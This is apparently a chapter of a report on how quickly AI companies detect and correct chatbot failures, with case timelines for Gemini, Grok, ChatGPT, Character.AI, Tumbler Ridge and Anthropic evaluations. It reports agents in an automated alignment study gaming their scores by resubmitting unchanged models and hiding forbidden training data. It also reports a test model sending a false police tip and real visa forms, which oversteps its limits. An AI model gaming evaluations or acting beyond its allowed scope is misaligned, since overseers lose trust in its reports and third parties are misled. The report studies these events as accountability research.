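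All the users were simulated, and the shopping models mostly learned only to complete a purchase. Larger models may judge themselves better, but they can't recover information the user never had. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin may sincerely thank it for an answer that puts them in hospital two days later.

Complaints are biased too, because most people who suffer harm never report it. Suppose 2,000 users complain that a chatbot was too cautious, while ten receive a harmful answer and only one of them reports it. Training on the raw complaints would push the model towards less caution, because 2,000 complaints would favour that change and only one would oppose it. Weighting reports by severity would help, but the company would still know nothing about the other nine harmful answers.

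### Why a new set of weights needs new tests

Every remedy that changes the weights has another drawback. By the time a model is in use, it may have test results, outside reviews and sometimes an official approval, all for one exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary retraining produces a different file, so the testers have to start again.

Their method tries to avoid this by using the rounding in compressed models. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, together with a scale that many weights share. If the neighbouring values are 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20, anything between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.10. An update can therefore move a weight from 0.10 to 0.13, and rounding it again restores 0.10. The update is a separate file, which the company can subtract to undo the change exactly.

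In published Qwen and Gemma models, the method stored 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues also taught a model with 8 billion weights six sets of facts in sequence, rehearsing old material between them. The model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but learned about half as much from the last set as from the first.

The update leaves the original file intact, but Liu and colleagues state that the original's test results don't carry over to the updated model, because the weights in use and the model's behaviour have changed. Their method lets a company restore the original model exactly if an update goes wrong. A hospital would still have to test the update before relying on it, unless its regulator had approved that kind of change in advance.

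### Can AI agents find the fix?

Repairing a model takes time partly because developers must search for a training method that works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this search to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten failures in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting a flawed goal, and concealing uncertainty.

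For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results. They could see their scores on three to five tests but not the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

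A rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives c = 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n), which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one version of a problem and ignoring the others. Methods were also rejected if they clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.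 But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence against repairing a chatbot using only the conversation in a complaint. A model can learn to reject the reported wording while the cause remains, and the company's own test will then wrongly show that the problem has gone.

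An early trial suggests that the approach could also work on much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

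Such agents could shorten only the part of a repair they work on. In the invented example with a filter on day 5 and new weights on day 120, suppose the search for a training method takes 40 days and agents cut it to 2. The new weights would arrive on day 82, and total harmful conversations would fall from 165 to 127. Detecting the failure, writing the tests and checking the new version would take as long as before.

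The checks would also have to cover the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the paper reports as successes came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The results may not carry over to failures that nobody can measure well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no test to improve against when a failure is new or too rare, and that some failures may appear only after days of work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could also produce a convincing result with a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then release the model, wrongly believing that it had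 fixed the problem.

A chatbot gradually isolating a teenager from friends and family is one such failure. Anyone writing a test for it would have to decide where in several months of conversation the chatbot went wrong, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of answers even when judging them singly.

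## How quickly did companies stop failures that the public could see?

Some failures are obvious without a clinician or a test set. When a chatbot posts an offensive reply on a social network, anyone can see and copy it, and the post is dated. Outsiders can then reconstruct much of the timeline without the company's logs, although they depend on the company to learn when its staff noticed the problem and what caused it.

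Google's Gemini had a highly visible failure in February 2024. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one in July 2025 and a much larger one that began in December 2025. Each time, the company responsible acted within about a week of the public outcry, but it did not always fix the problem quickly.

### Gemini's pictures of people

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation, including pictures of people, to the chatbot it was about to rename Gemini. Around 20 February, users began sharing absurd results in large numbers. Requests for German soldiers of 1943, for example, produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google admitted on 21 February that some historical pictures were inaccurate, and the next day it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

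Google explained the cause on 23 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. He also wrote that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Anyone could check the dates of the launch and the pause, but Google is the only source for the explanation.

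Google paused the feature three weeks after launch, about two days after the complaints spread. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late February that he hoped to have it back within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it on 28 August, with a new image model and for paying subscribers first. The pause stopped the harmful pictures but also left users without the harmless ones for six months.

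### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies in public to anyone who mentions it. On 8 July 2025 it posted replies praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI disabled the replies that afternoon, California time, and published an apology with an explanation of the cause on 12 July.

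According to xAI, a software update late on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions for Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Grok therefore echoed users' extremist remarks. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, found the responsible lines by testing variations of the instructions, and deleted the old code. The update had been live for about 16 hours.

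If xAI's account is right, the fault lay outside the model's weights, so xAI could correct it without any training. The account is unusually specific, but outsiders could see only the posts and the system prompts that xAI chose to publish. Days before the episode, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it also deleted that line on 8 July. Outsiders can't tell how much this deliberate change contributed compared with the accidental one.

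### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit any picture on the network with Grok. Many used the feature to undress strangers. They would reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly underneath.

The new feature made an existing problem much worse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) says that such requests to Grok's account had been increasing since August and escalated throughout December. In the nine days after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's analysis for The New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

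| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Requests to undress people multiply | Outside researchers |
| 29 December | Musk announces image editing on X | Company |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation | Authorities |
| 3 January | Musk warns users who make illegal content that they will face consequences | Company |
| 4 January | xAI strengthens safeguards against sexualised images of children | Company's lawyers, two months later |
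| 9 January | X limits Grok's images to paying users | Company, confirmed by outsiders |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | Company |
| 20 January | Safeguards for real people cover Grok on X and its website worldwide | Company's lawyers, two months later |
| 9 March | A Dutch charity can still make a video of a real man undressing | Charity, accepted by a court |

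By the company's count, the first mitigation therefore came 6 days after the announcement. The first one that outsiders could confirm at the time came 11 days after the announcement. Conger and colleagues date the paid limit to 8 January, probably because it was still the 8th in California.

It is harder to say when the company first responded. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post may not have come from anyone at xAI. An early statement from X's safety team addressed child sexual abuse material but not pictures of adults, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*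 (Nolan, 2026) reports that many victims who complained to X said it had not answered them and had left the images up.

### How many of the images were sexualised?

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from CCDH, the campaign group that also tested ChatGPT. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of an AI tool, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, the sample gives about 3 million sexualised images (190 a minute), including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

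A random sample of this size puts the larger total between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the AI tool.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) included images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing in its estimate of 3 million sexualised images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell which images showed real people, which were already sexualised before Grok edited them, or who had consented. The number of people Grok undressed against their will could be well below 3 million.

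Other researchers measured different things over different days. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to look for sexualised women in 525,000 images and checked some of the results by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, used a Google model to classify 20,000 images. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day's output in early January.

| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
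|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women, counted conservatively | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | 85% |

Oh counted about 6,700 such images an hour. If these were 85 per cent of all images, the total was about 7,900 an hour, but the count by Conger and colleagues averages about 20,000. Oh may have missed many images or chosen a quiet day.

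Even the lowest share is far higher than the rate of failures that are hard to find in logs. If 41 per cent of images were sexualised, an employee who looked at ten random images would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one sexualised image. Difficulty in finding the problem can't explain a delay of several days.

### A fix on X, but not everywhere

AI Forensics measured Grok's output on X again on 13 and 14 January. Fewer than 10 per cent of images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. AI Forensics concluded that X had introduced some safeguards.

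X did not announce its block on undressing real people until 14 January, so at least part of the improvement probably came before the announcement. X may have switched the block on early. The paid limit may also have changed what people asked for, since verified users made 22 per cent of the images before 9 January and nearly all of them afterwards.

The limit also reduced the number of images, which a percentage doesn't show. Suppose that Grok was making 100 images an hour on X, 53 of them showing people in minimal attire, and that verified users asked for the same things at the same rate after the limit. Grok would then make 22 images an hour, about 12 of them showing people in minimal attire. Once the share fell to 10 per cent, there would be about two. In this simple calculation, the crude payment rule accounts for most of the drop from 53 to about two, though it would account for less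 if people subscribed to keep the feature.

That did little to reassure people who were still being targeted. Nolan reports that the British government accused X of turning the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said many of the accounts making explicit pictures of her were already verified.

Grok is also available through its own app and website, where the restrictions were looser. On 9 January anyone could still generate pictures in the app without paying, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than the images on X. On 19 January it was still finding pictures of people who might be minors, and it passed them to the French authorities. Conger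 and colleagues wrote on 22 January that X's latest restrictions did not cover the app or the website.

The company's lawyers later said that safeguards for real people had covered the website since at least 20 January, but did not list the app. Their account doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Conger and colleagues, who were describing sexual content in general, which need not show a real person.

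A filter on Grok's X account does not apply when someone uploads the same photograph to the app. The public could see the pictures on X but was much less likely to see those that people made privately elsewhere, so anyone who judged the repair by Grok's public posts would have thought it more complete than it was.

X also had to deal with the pictures Grok had already posted. Unlike most chatbot answers, these pictures were public and could go on harming the people in them. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible. Even after X removed a post, the picture often remained available at its direct URL.

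### A court asks for proof

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, demanded on 4 February that xAI and X stop producing intimate images of real people without their consent. It received no substantive reply for 30 days. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed such images. Three days later, the charity's staff uploaded a photograph of a real man and had Grok make a video of him undressing.

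The companies repeated the charity's prompts and reported that the Grok feature within X refused them, but the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found this insufficient. The companies maintained that Grok could not produce child abuse material, but they had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages because such prompts are prohibited. They had also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. The judge could not see why the January safeguards apparently did not cover the app.

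xAI argued that users make the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whoever else may be liable. On 26 March the court banned xAI from producing sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, and from producing child abuse material in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok while the violations continued. Each of the three companies involved faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million.

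*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that this was the first binding order by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent. The charity's successful test came 70 days after the editing feature launched, so the correction latency was at least 70 days. One video is enough to show why a claimed fix needs testing on every product, but not to measure how often Grok's safeguards failed by then.

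### What regulators have done since

Regulators opened cases quickly but have been much slower to reach conclusions. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has made no findings yet, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. That case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

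Both cases concern Grok on X. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app or website. The law therefore had much the same gap as X's first restrictions. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December and may help close it. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are more useful than vigorous enforcement of the old ones.

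The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies on 23 November. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its safeguards were false or misleading, partly because users could still make sexualised images through the app and website. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and reports offenders to the police. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that the British member of parliament Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards.

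In its statement of 14 January, X described new restrictions but did not explain why the old safeguards had let the images through. Virginia's lawsuit offers one explanation, which no court has yet tested. In it, the state quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

### Why were some responses faster than others?

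Companies responded most quickly when anyone could see the bad outputs, the company had recently changed something it could undo, and the public was angry. All three were also true of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company first mitigated after about three days. Because every fast case had all three features, these cases can't show which of them made companies respond quickly.

Claude Code's decline also followed recent changes and drew public complaints, but Anthropic took about five weeks to reverse the first change, perhaps because the symptoms varied so much. Failures caused by recent changes seem to be faster to fix only if engineers can tell which change to undo.

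xAI acted more slowly in the second Grok episode than in the first. In July it switched off Grok's replies within a day. In January it took 11 days to limit a new feature to paying users, even though the outputs were just as visible, it could have switched the feature off, and public pressure was even stronger, including investigations in several countries.

Commercial interest may explain the difference. The July posts embarrassed xAI without any obvious benefit, while image editing attracted users. X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, and Indicator counted at least 30 posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth on 7 and 8 January. xAI may also have struggled to separate abusive edits from harmless ones, especially with a safety team that reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. But that difficulty explains a slow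 repair better than the lack of a pause, since Google stopped generating all pictures of people in 2024 when it couldn't separate good ones from bad ones.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to judge. X imposed the paid limit the day after the Commission ordered it to preserve documents about Grok. It announced the block on undressing people the day California opened an investigation, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok. This timing is only weak evidence that pressure worked, because officials took so many actions in one week that almost any step by X would have closely followed one of them.

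These episodes are also well known because they were visible and caused an outcry. A fairer comparison would include public failures that few people complained about, but those are seldom documented well enough to establish when they began and ended. Internal records would help more. They could show whether xAI's staff raised the alarm in December, which would suggest that managers chose to delay, or whether nobody had looked, which would suggest poor monitoring. The Commission's preservation order covers such records, but only until the end of 2026.

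## How quickly did companies act on harms that were hidden or slow to build up?

Anyone on X could see the pictures Grok had altered, but usually only the user sees a private chatbot conversation. If the user dies, relatives may find the messages weeks later, and the company may first hear of them from a lawyer. An agent's mistake can also go unnoticed, because the people who receive its message don't know an AI system wrote it.

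These cases are harder to date than the public ones, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from lawsuits. Courts have so far made almost no findings about what the chatbots did or whether they caused a death.

### ChatGPT and Adam Raine

Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He began asking it about suicide in January 2025 and died on 11 April. His parents found the conversations on his phone.

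| Date | Days since his death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 137 | His parents sue. OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations |
| 2 September | 144 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September | 153 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, demands information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions |
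| 29 September | 171 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| 3 October | 175 | OpenAI releases a retrained default model |
| 6 November | 209 | Other users and families file seven more lawsuits |
| 20 January 2026 | 284 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages, with stricter settings for those who seem to be under 18 |

The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help with a note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while he was still alive. If this is right, the software flagged the danger months before anyone at the company is known to have looked at the case. This counts as detection only if a flag reached a person who could act on it, and the number of flags doesn't show whether one did.

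OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025 it argued that ChatGPT had suggested many times that he seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken its terms. Those terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid everyone from bypassing the safeguards. These are legal arguments, not findings, and they don't conflict with the company's admission that long conversations could weaken its safeguards.

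The retrained model came 175 days after the death, and 137 of those days passed before the lawsuit. OpenAI then introduced two substantial changes in 38 days. The lawsuit may have brought these changes forward, but it may not have been the reason the work began. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had already been consulting doctors about users in distress, and on 4 August it had added reminders to take a break from long sessions. The clinicians' work behind the October update would also have been hard to organise from scratch in 38 days.

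Parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours of use, switch off features and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. Parents who don't know that their child confides in a chatbot are among the least likely to link accounts. Age estimation requires nothing from the family, but the software will sometimes mistake a child for an adult.

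It isn't clear when the failure started either. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules in May 2024 by telling the model to stay in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them. Counting from then, OpenAI took about 17 months to release the retrained model, rather than six. Staying in the conversation can be reasonable, because a chatbot that abruptly ends it may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. But OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken as conversations get longer.

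OpenAI kept adding safeguards in 2026, including the notes about danger signs in a user's earlier chats. By November, Oregon had sued the company and CCDH's testers had found that alerts to parents almost never arrived. The failure therefore still has no correction date more than a year after the first mitigations, so its correction latency cannot be measured yet.

### Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where users talk to invented personalities, many written by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to one based on a character from a television series. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. His death became the first connected with the app to be widely publicised.

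| Date | Days since his death | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | 237 | On the day of the lawsuit, announced messages pointing users to a crisis line, changes to its models for minors, and a reminder after an hour of use |
| 12 December 2024 | 288 | Announced a separate model for users under 18, days after two Texas families had sued |
| 25 March 2025 | 391 | Offered parents a weekly summary of their child's activity |
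| 29 October 2025 | 609 | Said it would end open-ended chat for minors, with a limit of two hours a day until then |
| 25 November 2025 | 636 | Ended open-ended chat for minors |

Character.AI announced its first safeguards on the day Garcia sued, but it almost certainly started building them earlier. It said it had been working on safety for the previous six months. As with OpenAI, the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the work itself. The last step was different because the company withdrew its main feature from a whole group of customers, which it had not done in the 13 months after the lawsuit.

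By then Character.AI was under pressure from several sources. The FTC had included it in its September inquiry, more families had sued, and California had passed its law on companion chatbots. On 28 October, the day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The order of events doesn't show which of these mattered most.

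One of those regulators was eSafety, Australia's online safety agency. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025, when Character.AI already had its separate model for minors. Character.AI and three smaller companies in the inquiry had no robust way to establish users' ages. They relied on app store ratings, what users said about themselves at sign-up, or both. A 13-year-old who entered a false date of birth could therefore miss the protection intended for 13-year-olds.

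In those three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports from users worldwide about self-harm material. The company was receiving evidence of failures, although the figure doesn't show how many children were involved or how serious each case was.

No trial established what part the app played in Setzer's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, but at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued because of its ties to the company, agreed to settle with her and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not publish. The families may have obtained compensation, but the public did not get the explanation that Bovens' definition of accountability requires. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, so a court may still examine the company's conduct.

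Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in one of the Colorado cases, died in November 2023 after using the app, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. If the count starts from her death, the company took 748 days to end open-ended chat for minors, instead of 636. There may be earlier cases that no relative has connected with a chatbot.

### What companies changed after inquiries

On 16 October 2025 eSafety asked the AI companion providers Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI how they protected children and how many people they employed to keep users safe. It said choosing these four didn't mean it was more worried about them than about others.

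The answers showed that some companies lacked basic safety measures. When Chai and Nomi detected self-harm in a message, they did not direct the user to help, and Chub AI did not check messages for self-harm at all. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Neither had tested all its models by deliberately trying to provoke harmful outputs.

Fixing these problems did not require difficult machine learning. Showing a crisis line when a filter detects a message about suicide takes far less work than retraining a model, and Character.AI had announced such a feature a year earlier. For the smaller companies, a more likely explanation seems to be that nobody was responsible for safety.

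After receiving the notices, the companies reported changes that they had made or intended to make:

| Company | Changes |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Restricted open-ended chat, added age checks, and introduced software that judges the emotional tone of text |
| Chai | Restricted free access to its companions, redirected messages about certain harms as users sent them, and improved its system for user reports |
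| Nomi | Added age checks and better detection of child abuse and self-harm material |
| Chub AI | Blocked access from Australia |

The list comes from the companies and mixes finished work with plans, so it is weaker evidence than a test would be. It also can't show that the notices caused the changes. Character.AI's new restrictions were also a response to several pressures in the United States. The notices are a more convincing explanation for Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia, which happened while eSafety was asking the company about protecting children. The withdrawal protected Australian children who didn't disguise their location, but it didn't correct the app for children elsewhere.

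By March 2026 some safeguards had become common among the largest companies. That month Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners, held a workshop with companies, clinicians and people who had experienced a crisis. Its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts the companies' responses to distressed users into six common types, ranging from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as "grounding", which directs a person's attention to their immediate surroundings.

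The companies still had trouble with long conversations, checking users' ages and protecting privacy. Even a good assessment of an individual predicts suicide poorly, and some users would rather keep talking to an AI than accept a referral to a person. Partnership on AI also lists measuring the outcomes that matter as an unsolved problem. An inquiry can easily establish whether a company shows a crisis line, but it is much harder to find out whether the people who see it are any safer. If a regulator checks only whether companies show crisis lines, the main result will be that more companies show them.

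### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged conversations about gun violence by the person who later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company banned the account that month. OpenAI did not contact the police until after the shooting on 10 February 2026, about eight months later. The Wall Street Journal made the flagged account public later that February.

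OpenAI said in February that the conversations had not met its threshold for telling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It added that involving the police too readily could intrude on users' privacy and distress young people and their families. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia alleges Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested the claim.

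There was a case for the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year with violent conversations, and one belongs to a future attacker. If they refer every account to the police, 4,999 referrals will be mistaken. If the police can properly investigate only 500, chosen at random, they have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the attacker. A strict threshold gives the police a list short enough to investigate, but it may leave out the attacker. The real trade-off depends on how well reviewers can distinguish the attacker's account from the others.

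OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring cases to police within weeks of the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, it said it would refer more cases, including some in which a user had not stated a target, a method and a time. It promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said the new rules would have led it to refer the account in June 2025. Altman apologised to the town in April.

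The reason for the promise about returning users was that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name. Banning an account is a quick mitigation, but the banned person can open another one in minutes.

For Raine and Setzer, much of the known delay came before a lawsuit brought the case to public attention. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI knew about the original account in June and took its first step the same month, so detecting the account better would not have helped. The delay came from a decision about whom to tell. Outsiders can't judge how reasonable that decision was without reading the conversations, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company has refused to share them with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The messages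 may look much more alarming now than they did to a reviewer who had seen thousands like them.

The province sued in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, which suggests it doesn't think the February promises are enough. Witnesses to the attack had announced 30 lawsuits a few weeks before. According to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier, David Eby, blamed those lawsuits on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

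### A false tip and twenty visa forms

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a message about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks for itself on randomly chosen pages of real websites and then carried them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive.

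| Date | Days since the tip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2026 | 0 | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic tells the public |

Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police knew, or 89 per cent. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", but if a law had required Anthropic to notify them within 72 hours of the discovery, they would have heard only six days earlier, on day 75.

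The police could not have shortened the delay much themselves. Their system had marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to a detective. Even a detective who had read it would have had no reason to suspect an AI company. This is the practical argument for GovAI's recommendation on attributing agents' actions. If each agent's messages reliably showed their origin, the recipient could raise the alarm without waiting for the developer to search its records.

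Anthropic disclosed the tip together with the visa applications that another of its models had sent to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic found them in late September, about four or five months after the first, and told the department on 8 October. If Anthropic had caught the first application in May and fixed the test, the model would probably not have submitted the other 19.

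Anthropic found these cases through an internal review that had begun in July, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). If so, the review took up to three months to find them. That is slow, but Anthropic might not have found them at all without the review, since neither the police nor the State Department had complained.

The Super Intelligence Force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic's description of the damage seems fair on the known facts, since the tip went to spam and, like the visa applications, was at most a near miss. But the spam filter was not Anthropic's safeguard, and the next false tip might have reached a detective or named a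 real person.

Anthropic's first mitigation was to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. The cutoff is quick and effective for the tests, but it makes them less like real use.

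It does not help customers, however. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, and a business that gives it a web browser uses the same weights. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but customers will benefit only when they switch to a retrained version. Until then they depend on their own instructions to the model, which may have the same gap as Anthropic's.

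### The cases compared

The table below counts days from the date in the first column. For the two teenagers, this is the date of death, because nobody agrees on when the chatbots' failures began. "By" marks the latest possible day when the exact day isn't known, and a dash means no date is given.

| Case and starting date | Detection | First mitigation | Disclosure | Remedy | Pressure that came first |
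|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people, 1 February 2024 | By day 20 | Day 21 | Day 20 | Feature withdrawn, then a new image model | Complaints on social media |
| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer, 28 February 2024 | By day 237 | By day 237 | Day 237 | Warnings and a separate model for minors; open-ended chat withdrawn from them on day 636 | Lawsuits, later also inquiries and proposed laws |
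| ChatGPT and Adam Raine, 11 April 2025 | By day 137 | By day 171 | Day 137 | Parental controls, a model update, age estimates | Lawsuit, then the FTC's inquiry |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 24 April 2025 | Day 3 | Day 3 | By day 5 | New system prompt, then rollback | Users' complaints |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Same month | Same month | About 8 months | Account banned; new rules on telling the police after the attack | None known before the ban; public anger before the new rules |
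| Grok's antisemitic posts, 7 July 2025 | Day 1 | Day 1 | By day 5 | Replies switched off, instructions deleted | Public outcry |
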